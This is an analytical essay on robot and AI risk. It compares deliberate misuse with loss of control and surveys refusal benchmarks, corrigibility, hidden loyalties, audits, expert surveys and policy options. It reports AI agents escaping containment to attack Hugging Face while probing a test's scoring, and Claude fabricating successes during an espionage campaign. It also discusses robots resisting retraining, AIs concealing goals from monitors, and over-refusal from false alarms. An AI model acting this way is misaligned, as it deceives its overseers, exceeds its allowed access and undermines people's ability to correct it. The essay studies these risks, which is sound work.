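The moral robot gets all three cases right only because it judges each one well. On another freezing night, a man outside says he will die of cold. He has actually come to attack his former wife, who works there, and the owner gave the order to protect her. The moral robot believes him and opens the door. Either of the other two robots would have kept her safe. A robot that is allowed to overrule its owner when it has good reasons can also do so wrongly, because it reasons badly or because someone has lied to it.

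### Tests of refusal

Researchers have begun to test whether the models that might direct robots recognise harmful orders. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, gave four chatbots from December 2023 a list that included 31 harmful tasks. They told each chatbot to imagine that a language model was controlling a robot with arms and receiving accurate descriptions of what the robot's cameras saw. They then asked whether each task was acceptable and whether it was feasible.

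HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, rated 10 of the harmful tasks acceptable. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, accepted 8, Google's Gemini accepted 3 and Microsoft's Copilot accepted 1. The only harmful task that all four accepted was moving people's mobility aids out of reach without permission. All four rejected "sexual predation" when it was named, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes, which described such an act without naming it.

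In another version of the test, Azeem and colleagues asked only whether each task was feasible. Errors then affected about a fifth of all tasks, including harmless ones, compared with about an eighth when they also asked whether each task was acceptable. Just asking about acceptability seems to have helped, though they ran each version once and did not try to measure the difference precisely.

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, Mistral 7B, for discrimination. In one test, a robot needed help with a heavy box and had to choose between two people. GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the person without a disability, whatever the other person's disability was. On average, its probability of choosing the person without a disability was 0.98 higher. The gap was 0.67 when the task was cooking dinner. Mistral 7B tended to favour disabled people. No owner had asked the models to discriminate,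 so a robot can treat people unfairly without a malicious controller.

Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it approves even one harmful task. All four chatbots failed by that standard. The standard is reasonable for deciding whether to put a model in charge of a robot in somebody's home, but it doesn't distinguish a model that fails once from one that fails ten times. The chatbots also filled in a table rather than moving a robot, and a real robot might have further safeguards or might do worse.

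Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a much larger test called the ASIMOV benchmark. They started with real pictures from robots' cameras, had one AI model suggest a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and another draw it in. The first model then wrote instructions for a robot in that scene, some harmless and some not. Other questions came from hospital injury reports and from moral dilemmas, some based on science fiction. The part reserved for testing has 2,273 actions or instructions, and people voted on the right answer for 1,140 of them.

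Sermanet and colleagues also tested what they call robot constitutions, lists of rules in plain language that a model reads before it decides. A rule might cover fire hazards, so that a robot cook doesn't leave the kitchen with the stove on. They had AI generate many rules from the dangerous scenes and then amend them to allow for exceptions. Amending one generated constitution raised its agreement with human judgements from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best result was 84.3 per cent, higher than with human-written rules or no rules.

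That still leaves roughly one disagreement in six. Some are probably cases in which the model was too cautious. Many of the questions are also about accidents, where the person giving the order usually doesn't mind being stopped, whereas a malicious owner will try again. Researchers have already defeated the safeguards of commercial robots in use, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge. Both tests used models that developers have since replaced with far more capable ones, so although the methods will stay useful for longer, the failure rates are weak evidence of what a robot would do in late 2026.

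### False alarms

A robot that can refuse harmful orders may also refuse harmless ones. Suppose that robots receive a million orders, of which 100 are seriously harmful, and that they refuse 95 per cent of the harmful orders and 1 per cent of the rest. They would refuse 95 harmful orders and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99 per cent of their refusals would be mistakes. Owners would soon demand a way to overrule the robots, and malicious owners could use that override too.

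If the robots wrongly refused only 1 in 100,000 harmless orders, a million such orders would produce about 10 false alarms, and 9 in 10 refusals would be right. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a robot should refuse only when the harm is grave and obvious. Such a robot would do little to prevent petty cruelty, but owners would have less reason to remove the safeguard.

Some customers will object to any refusal, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), that prediction hasn't come true. So buyers can't be relied on to insist on robots that refuse harmful orders.

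### Refusal without resistance

False alarms are merely a nuisance as long as people can correct the robot. Suppose Anna's robot comes to believe, wrongly, that Paul's insulin is poisoning him. It refuses to bring him his injections, so Anna calls an engineer to retrain it. But because the robot believes the insulin is poison, it will also believe that retraining would make it poison Paul, so it has a reason to refuse the retraining too.

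Suppose instead that Anna really does want to poison Paul. The robot refuses to help, so she pays someone to retrain it, and it allows the retraining. Unlike the first robot, this one accepts correction, and Paul dies as a result. The two situations look the same to the robot. Better judgement would help it tell them apart, but people want to be able to correct robots because they can't be sure the robots' judgement is good.

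One proposed answer is that a robot should be free to refuse an order, as long as it does so openly and never resists being switched off or retrained. It would act like a conscientious objector who won't fight but doesn't run from the police. If it wrongly refuses to give the insulin, Anna can give the injection herself. The mistake causes her some trouble, and Paul could die from it only if nobody else is there to help.

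This kind of refusal counters misuse only by withholding the robot's labour. It resembles General Xu's refusal, which failed because the leadership could replace him. But if every robot in an army runs the same software, they all refuse at once, and the ruler has no obedient unit to send in their place. Whether the refusal holds then depends on who can update the software, because a single update could make them all obey by morning.

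The people who give a robot orders should not be able to retrain it alone. An army could require several officials from different branches of government to approve any change to its robots' limits, while letting any one of them order the robots to stand down. For a household robot, the maker might control retraining and have to publish every change. Neither arrangement works if the owner has the model's parameters and can retrain it himself. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss AI chips that run only agents certified as law-following by an official or private body. Such chips would stop most owners from getting around the limits, but not a government that controls the certifying body.

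### Published rules and outside audits

The maker is harder to restrain, because whoever trains the refusal can also leave it out or make an exception for himself. Publishing the rules helps a little. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest the law could require developers to disclose which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably they follow them. Sermanet and colleagues favor written constitutions partly because ordinary people can read and change them. If a robot's published rules put the head of state above the law, journalists and legislators can object before the army buys the robot.

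But a published rule describes only what the maker claims to have trained, and a maker who had given the robots a secret loyalty probably wouldn't disclose it, so someone else has to test them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want proof that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before the agents receive government power. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow an agent in such a role only if it scored well enough on a test of this kind. They prefer this to suing afterwards, because officials and governments are often immune from lawsuits and a capable AI might hide what it had done.

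Tests of behaviour are good at finding a robot that often breaks the law, but they are likely to miss one that breaks it only once, for one person. If the circumstances that reveal a secret loyalty occur in one test in a million, an auditor who runs 10,000 random tests has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. Auditors therefore need to talk to the engineers and see how the maker trained the robot, including the training data, the instructions and the record of who changed what. They also need to check that the robots in the barracks run the version they examined, and to repeat the audit after each important update.

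O'Keefe and colleagues also consider banning governments from using AI agents in some roles. They take no firm position but doubt that a broad ban would be wise. Citizens would miss out on better services, rival states might use AI agents anyway, and officials may need trustworthy AI to supervise the AI of private companies. The case for a ban is stronger for robots that guard parliaments or prisons, at least until auditors can find hidden loyalties more reliably than makers can hide them. Human guards may also be secretly loyal to a plotter, but the plotter has to recruit each one separately, whereas a maker could build the same loyalty into many robots at once.

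## How misuse and loss of control are compared

An auditor who has only one month to examine a robot army may have to choose between searching for a hidden loyalty to some person and searching for a goal that nobody meant the robots to have. Governments and research funders face a similar choice on a larger scale, because they have limited money and few qualified people. Most writing on how to choose is about AI in general, but it also applies to robots that such AI would direct.

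### Six criteria

People who compare the two dangers usually weigh some mix of how likely each is, how bad it would be, whether anyone could recover from it, how soon it might come, how many people already work on it, and how much additional work would help.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that over the next ten years there is a 20 per cent chance that a small group uses robots to kill a million people, a 3 per cent chance that a ruler uses a robot army to end elections permanently, and a 1 per cent chance of an AI takeover that kills all eight billion people. The attack is the most likely of the three, but the takeover has the most expected deaths, 80 million against 200,000 for the attack. The chance of a takeover would have to fall below 1 in 40,000 for the attack to have more expected deaths.

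A ruler backed by robots may kill few people, so his rule is the least serious of these outcomes if they are ranked by deaths. It ranks higher if the measure is whether people can recover. Survivors of an attack can recover and guard against the next one, while extinction is permanent. Past dictatorships have often ended through mutinies, strikes or the dictator's death, and robots might prevent at least the first two.

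The expected number of deaths from a takeover also depends heavily on its probability, which nobody can measure. If a takeover would kill all eight billion people, a 10 per cent chance of one gives 800 million expected deaths. A 0.001 per cent chance gives 80,000, fewer than for the attack.

How many people already work on a danger and how useful more work would be affect what one more researcher or one more million pounds would achieve, but not how big the danger is. A funder could therefore believe that takeover is the worst danger and still pay for work on coups.

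### Misuse comes first

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an essay from before the release of GPT-4, argues that people will have very capable, though not yet superhuman, AI before anyone has AI that could take over, and that some of them will use it to do harm. Its reasons are that AI improves step by step and that each new system soon reaches nearly everybody. The essay gives the example of image generators. OpenAI stopped users of DALL-E from making pornography or pictures of famous people, but these were among the first things people made with Stable Diffusion, which was freely available.

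The essay responds to the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15 per cent if AGI arrives by 2070. According to the essay, that figure depends on the unstated assumption that humanity first survives the deliberate misuse of weaker systems. In the discussion below the essay, the author suggests that the figure is well below 5 per cent without this assumption.

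For misuse alone to bring 15 per cent down to 5, it would have to stop humanity from reaching the later danger in two cases out of three. The author also counts cases in which work against misuse makes alignment easier or slows AI research, so the requirement is less extreme, but it is still a lot to expect of AI weaker than AGI. One commenter objected that misuse can only pre-empt a later catastrophe if it is on the scale of extinction. The author replied that somebody will tell each new release to become superintelligent and destroy humanity, and that an AI with those orders would become dangerous earlier than one with harmless orders. The commenter thought it would be only slightly earlier, so preventing it would gain little time.

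The commenter has the stronger argument. The timing of misuse is a good reason to start work on it early, but it doesn't make misuse the greater danger. If a house has a roof that will leak this winter and foundations that will give way in ten years, the owner should call the roofer first, even though the leak isn't necessarily the worse problem.

The essay also claims that an AGI that won't do harm even when a cunning enemy orders it to will almost certainly not do harm unasked. Another commenter pointed out that this combines two tasks, building an AI that doesn't pursue harmful goals of its own and keeping bad people from giving it orders. For example, checking every customer's criminal record would help a robot company with the second task but not the first.

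Commenters in the same discussion also compared two imaginary buttons. One would make every government commit to cooperating on AGI, though nobody would yet know how to align it. The other would give you a program that solves alignment but leave people as they are. The commenter who proposed the choice preferred cooperation, because the owner of the program would still have to persuade companies racing for profit to use it. Another preferred the program, because at least a solution would exist. They disagreed more about which obstacle is harder to remove than about how bad each danger is. The pessimism about persuasion has some support in the case of robots, because a method of making robots refuse massacres protects nobody if no army installs it.

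### Nobody stays in control

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would end up with goals nobody chose and would kill everyone while pursuing them. On their view, it makes no difference whether the maker is kind or cruel, because either would lose control.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the extinction doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They contrast it with a dominance doctrine, which predicts that the first country or company to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. Its AI would speed up AI research, so a small lead would keep growing. The AI would then design weapons, such as large coordinated drone swarms, that could disarm every rival at little cost.

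The two doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether the operators can keep a superintelligence under control. People who think the operators can will fear what the winner of the race might do with it, while people who think they can't will fear the race itself, regardless of who wins. Two people with the same low opinion of politicians may therefore rank misuse and loss of control differently because they disagree about engineering.

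Amadori and colleagues also describe a replacement doctrine. Its adherents expect AI to replace humans in much of their work, but not to enable one actor to defeat all the others or to cause extinction. These adherents worry about mass manipulation and extreme concentration of power, and give little weight to AI takeover when comparing risks.

The extinction doctrine applies to AI far beyond human ability, but a ruler could do great harm with less capable machines. The drones over Kherson did harm even though they needed human pilots. A robot force that could hold a capital for a week and would obey its commander might arrive years before AI that could outwit its makers. Defenders of the doctrine can answer that humanity would survive such a ruler. That answer is strong if his rule is likely to end, but weaker if robots could keep him and his successors in power indefinitely, because both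 dangers would then be permanent.

The doctrine also depends on a forecast that methods of control won't be ready in time. If that forecast is nearly certain, almost nothing else matters. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less confident than that. At their level of confidence, the forecast is a strong reason to work on loss of control, but the conduct of the people in charge still matters.

### Coups and the argument from neglect

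Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought consider AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be worse than AI doing so. But he thinks the case for working to prevent coups is strong even if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover.

A hypothetical example shows how that could be true. Suppose that an AI takeover and a coup are equally likely, that 1,000 people work on preventing a takeover and 50 on preventing a coup, and that each doubling of either group reduces the risk it works on by the same proportion. One more person enlarges the small group by 2 per cent but the large one by only 0.1 per cent, so they would reduce the chance of a coup by twenty times as much as they would reduce the chance of a takeover. If a coup is a tenth as bad as a takeover, joining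 the small group still does twice as much good.

There is some evidence that governments neglect the concentration of power. According to TechTarget, they respond quickly to cybersecurity and other security threats, which existing agencies know how to handle, and much more slowly to problems that no agency is clearly responsible for. Its example is a White House order on voluntary early government access to new AI models, which followed reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. This evidence concerns policy, not how many researchers work on coups. It also shows that governments don't neglect misuse as a whole, since they pay attention to hackers and terrorists, though less to presidents and chief executives.

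Comparing human takeover with AI takeover raises an objection to preventing coups. Suppose that a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the value of the future and an AI takeover all of it, and that a human who seized power would end the race to build AI and so remove the danger of AI takeover. Then a coup would reduce the expected loss whenever the chance of AI takeover is otherwise above 10 per cent, and preventing one would make things worse.

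However, a ruler who wins at home may still be racing against other countries. A plotter who uses AI to seize power also makes an AI takeover easier. Most people oppose him, so he can't have many of them check the machines, and he has to arm the AI and trust it to give power back. If it does, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was already unlikely. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 30 per cent overall but only 5 per cent in the cases where a plotter would keep control of his robots. In those cases, his coup destroys 10 per cent of the future's value to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing it all, so on average it does more harm than good. In the other cases, his coup starts an AI takeover.

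This answers the objection for most coups, but not for every measure against them. Someone who thinks an AI takeover would be ten times as bad as a coup should check how each measure affects the risk of takeover before supporting it.

### Working on both

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety approach, Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI, so the defences differ. The approach doesn't rank the two risks.

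Against misuse, the plan is to test whether a model could help someone do severe harm. If it could, developers would protect its parameters from theft, train it to refuse, limit access to people they had vetted, and watch for attempts to get round the limits. Testers would then attack these defences with advantages a real attacker might lack, such as full knowledge of how the defences work. Against misalignment, the plan is first to try to train a model with good goals, using AI to help humans judge its behaviour. Because this might fail, developers would also restrict and monitor the model as a company would an employee it didn't trust. A robot maker who copied the plan would check who was giving the robot orders, and would also watch the robot when nobody was giving any.

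Shah and colleagues accept that many real cases would mix misuse and misalignment, and they would use defences against both in such cases. For instance, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own parameters. They also argue that developers have to prepare for severe harm before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause it. That favours working on both dangers, since the evidence needed to rank them may arrive too late.

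The gap in Shah and colleagues' plan is that their definition of misuse leaves out the developer's own bad intentions. They also exclude structural risks, because those often require new norms or institutions. Some of their measures would still restrain insiders. They want to limit how many people can access a model's parameters on their own, which would hinder a disloyal engineer, but would hinder a chief executive less, since he could lift the limit. They say that technical work is only half of what is needed and that governance must supply the rest, which is a fair defence of a technical plan. But a company could carry out the whole plan and still leave the public unprotected against its own leaders.

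Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants work on both. He published his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In it, he asks the reader to imagine a new country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to act ten times as fast as everyone else. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO worries humanity may not be mature enough for advanced AI* lists what he thinks a national security adviser should fear, including that the country acts on its own ("autonomy risks") and that somebody uses it to destroy or to seize power.

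Amodei thought models were probably nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a scientific or technical degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he puts more stress on international agreements for such misuse than for autonomy risks, but his remedies are otherwise much the same: a written constitution for the AI, transparency, ways to diagnose what is happening inside it, monitoring and legislation.

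In a later essay, Amodei writes that cyber risks are already here, biological risks may soon follow, and serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind". If the gaps are that short, the argument that misuse comes first is much weaker, because there would be no time to finish dealing with one danger before starting on the next. Amodei also runs a company that sells the technology, so he has an interest in concluding that careful developers can manage both dangers while they keep building.

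Critics have attacked him from both sides. *On The Adolescence of Technology* criticizes him for playing down the central danger and considering only modest gains in ability, as if progress would mostly stop once AI reached the level of his imaginary country. If progress continued, monitoring and diagnosis might fail against AI much more capable than its monitors. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes him for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another, which arms in response. On this view, stressing the threat from China makes the conflict he fears more likely.

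A country with a comfortable lead has time to test its AI properly, but only if it uses the lead for testing and its rival doesn't speed up. The security dilemma is a reason to expect the rival to speed up.

### Doubts about the division

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes Bob, a businessman who could rescue his struggling company by buying an AI that plans business strategy. He buys one even though he suspects that if everyone does the same, the AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. The systems eventually use all the resources in the universe to keep many twenty-first-century businesses nominally thriving. This sounds like misalignment because the systems are satisfying their own values, but it also sounds like misuse because Bob knowingly preferred it to a good future in which his business did worse. The makers and legislators who left the decision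 to Bob may have done so by accident.

Bob accepts the harm but doesn't aim for it, so a definition of misuse limited to deliberate harm may not cover him. His case is closer to structural risk, since a competitor would have bought the AI if he hadn't. Grace is still right that the disaster requires both a customer who doesn't care about the distant future and an AI with strange goals.

Ngo reaches a similar conclusion on engineering grounds. Monitoring what users ask of an AI requires much of the same equipment as monitoring what the AI does. Looking for an AI that will drop its good behaviour when it gets the chance resembles looking for a planted backdoor. Preventing an AI from sending another AI a message that makes it misbehave resembles preventing a person from sending one. If he is right, the auditor with one month has less of a dilemma than she thinks, because many of her tests for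 hidden loyalties would also find hidden goals.

Ngo would rather distinguish small actors from large ones. If terrorists are most likely to make biological weapons, that is a reason to keep capable models from the public. But armies have made some of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it. Ngo suggests that in that case open models might help the defenders more. Policies against "misuse" can therefore conflict, depending on whose misuse they are meant to prevent. He fears that AI safety could split into one camp worried about decentralised AI and another worried about centralised AI.

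The problem with dropping the division between misuse and loss of control altogether is that different measures work on humans and machines. A general may give up a plot for fear of prison. His robots have no such fear, but engineers who still have access to them can retrain them all in an afternoon. Shah and colleagues defend the division on these practical grounds, and say that their categories can overlap. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the division matters a good deal when people are deciding how to deter threats but little when they are looking for them.

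### What experts say

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey so far to compare misuse and loss of control directly. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland led the survey. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries answered up to three rounds of questions, and 214 completed all three. Between rounds, they could read one another's anonymous reasons and change their answers.

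For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for the three categories closest to the dangers discussed here. The misalignment figure without new measures was calculated by adding the reported fall to the figure with them.

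| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The figures for misuse seem higher than those for loss of control, but the differences are too small to support a ranking. The 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, and the one for centralisation of power from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. The categories also don't match the dispute well. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both armies and lone criminals, and "centralisation of power" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The category with the highest figure, 21.5 per cent, was dangerous capabilities, which can cause harm through either misuse or misalignment.

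The scale also doesn't distinguish between catastrophes of different severity. A cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody counts as catastrophic, and so does the death of everyone on Earth. Someone could therefore agree with every figure in the table and think that misuse is more likely to reach this threshold but that loss of control would be far worse.

As a share of the original risk, pragmatic measures reduced misalignment the most, by nearly half, and centralisation of power the least, by about two fifths. Misalignment might therefore be easier to reduce, though Saeri and colleagues warn against reading much into such differences. They didn't ask how well particular measures work, and experts may have imagined different ones. One participant called centralisation of power the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to profit from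 it.

Participants each chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them. Even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8 per cent of them. Centralisation of power came second with 23.5 per cent.

The sample has limits too. Some participants nominated themselves, 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America, and experts gave probabilities only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Specialists may know more about their own risk and also worry about it more. The panel members weren't forecasters with a record of accuracy. In forecasting tournaments on a much worse event, such as 800 million deaths, estimates of its probability by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

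Wording can change survey answers even when the outcome is the same. In 2023 Grace and other researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One group was asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another group was asked how likely this was to happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and the median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Surveys like these show that many informed people take both misuse and loss of control seriously, and the participants' written reasons are often useful. But we can't use the surveys to judge which danger is larger when the gap between the answers is smaller than the effect of rephrasing the question.

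### Two attacks

Two recent incidents give the comparison some evidence besides opinion. Both took place in software, without robots.

After noticing suspicious use of its model Claude in September 2025, Anthropic concluded that hackers working for the Chinese state had used it to break into other organisations' computers (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The hackers attacked about 30 organisations, including technology, finance and chemical companies (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude*, 2025), and got into a small number of them (Qasim, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, 2025). People chose the targets and made the main decisions, but Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers had told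 Claude that it was helping with legitimate security tests. Claude also made up some of the successes it reported, so the hackers had to check its results.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Nobody had told them to attack it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

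The espionage campaign was clearly misuse. The attack on Hugging Face began as misalignment, and for a few days nobody could correct the agents because their makers didn't know what the agents were doing. It was probably a deviation, the mildest degree on Stix and colleagues' scale, because OpenAI could still contain it. The attack shows that many AI agents can cooperate on something harmful that no person wanted, which people could previously dismiss as speculation, though it doesn't show that AI could take over a country.

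The incidents also undermine the idea that human direction always makes an attack more dangerous or easier to detect. The hackers had to keep deceiving Claude with a false story, and Anthropic could end their access by closing their accounts. The incident with OpenAI's agents required only a scored test and a gap in its containment, with no criminal involved. A robot maker who tested thousands of armed machines together would have reason to worry about a similar incident even if he trusted every customer.

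Two incidents can't settle whether misuse or loss of control is more common. Misuse cases are accumulating. The threat catalogue Malpedia, for example, attaches 37 group labels to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. But companies look for misuse by customers and have good reasons to publicise that they stopped it. They have weaker reasons to disclose that their own agents misbehaved, and almost none to disclose misuse by their own leaders. The incident record therefore probably overstates the share of harm that comes from outsiders.

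The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar imbalance in the evidence. Some of the risks it covers have already caused harm, while others "remain uncertain but potentially severe", according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Criminals and state-backed hackers were already using AI, though nobody had good figures on how often. Some developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues had mostly laboratory results, and experts disagreed widely about its likelihood. The report assesses the evidence but doesn't recommend policies, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* points out.

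That assessment predates the attack on Hugging Face, which provides some evidence of misalignment outside the laboratory. The imbalance in evidence would be a poor guide to the size of the risks in any case. Misuse produces many small cases long before a large one, because criminals start with whatever tools they have. An AI capable of taking over might produce few clear warnings, because it would have a reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed. There are also no past cases of a permanent catastrophe from either cause.

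### Which policies help with both

Nobody can rank the dangers with much confidence, so it helps to know which policies make sense without a ranking. The table sorts some common proposals by their most likely effects.

| Policy | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the race between developers | Lowers | Lowers |
| Outside assessment before release | Lowers | Lowers |
| Liability for developers | Lowers | Lowers |
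| Check who buys or rents robots | Lowers | Little effect |
| Require several officials to order an attack | Lowers | Little effect |
| Put all advanced AI in one national project | Raises the risk of a coup | May lower |
| Build AI that resists its operators | May lower | May raise |

A slower race gives engineers time to find unintended goals and legislatures time to decide whom a robot army should obey. It also weakens the excuse that a rival will get there first. Davidson suggests that governments unconvinced by the evidence for misalignment might still agree to slow down because of the risk of coups. But one country can't do this alone. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that a country that restricts dangerous AI remains exposed if others don't restrict it. The lead may also pass to whoever cares least about safety.

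Outside assessment helps guard against both misuse and loss of control, because inspectors who study a robot's training can look for signs of planted loyalties and unplanned goals. But whoever appoints the inspectors gains influence over the maker. A president who feared a coup by a chief executive might appoint his own allies as inspectors, which would make it easier for him to stage a coup himself. He would find this harder if the courts, the legislature and the opposition each appointed some of the inspectors.

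Liability makes a developer pay for harm that other people would otherwise bear. Saeri and colleagues see this as a way to correct a competition in which the careful company bears the costs and everybody shares the benefits. It should work well against robots that injure pedestrians and fleets that are easy to steal. It can't deter the worst cases directly, since no court would be left to award damages after human extinction, and anyone who seized power would control the courts. Still, a company that had paid for small failures would probably have better safeguards by the time a large one was possible.

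Other policies deal with only one danger. Checks on customers keep some murderers from getting robots, and requiring several officials to approve an attack restrains a rash commander, but neither would do much about a robot that has stopped taking orders. Alignment research targets takeover. Under the total-risk formula, whether it lowers the total risk depends on how likely people are to misuse the resulting aligned AI.

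The hardest choices are about policies that lower one risk and raise the other. A single national project could go at its own pace, at least if no other country was close behind, and would give thieves fewer places to steal from. It would also give a few officials exclusive access to the most powerful AI in the country. Publishing model weights has roughly the opposite effects. Racing to stay ahead of a hostile state may reduce the chance that its rulers dominate everyone else, but it also means less testing at home. Friederich's proposed AI, which resists its operators, would be harder to misuse but also harder to correct.

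When a policy would lower the risk of AI takeover but raise the risk of a human coup, the two have to be compared. Suppose a national project would cut the chance of a takeover by 2 percentage points and raise the chance of a coup by 3. The project is worth having only if a takeover would be more than one and a half times as bad as a coup. Someone who expects a takeover to cause extinction and a coup to bring a few decades of dictatorship would accept the project, but might not if they expected the dictatorship to last forever. In either case, they would lack good evidence for the estimated changes in risk.
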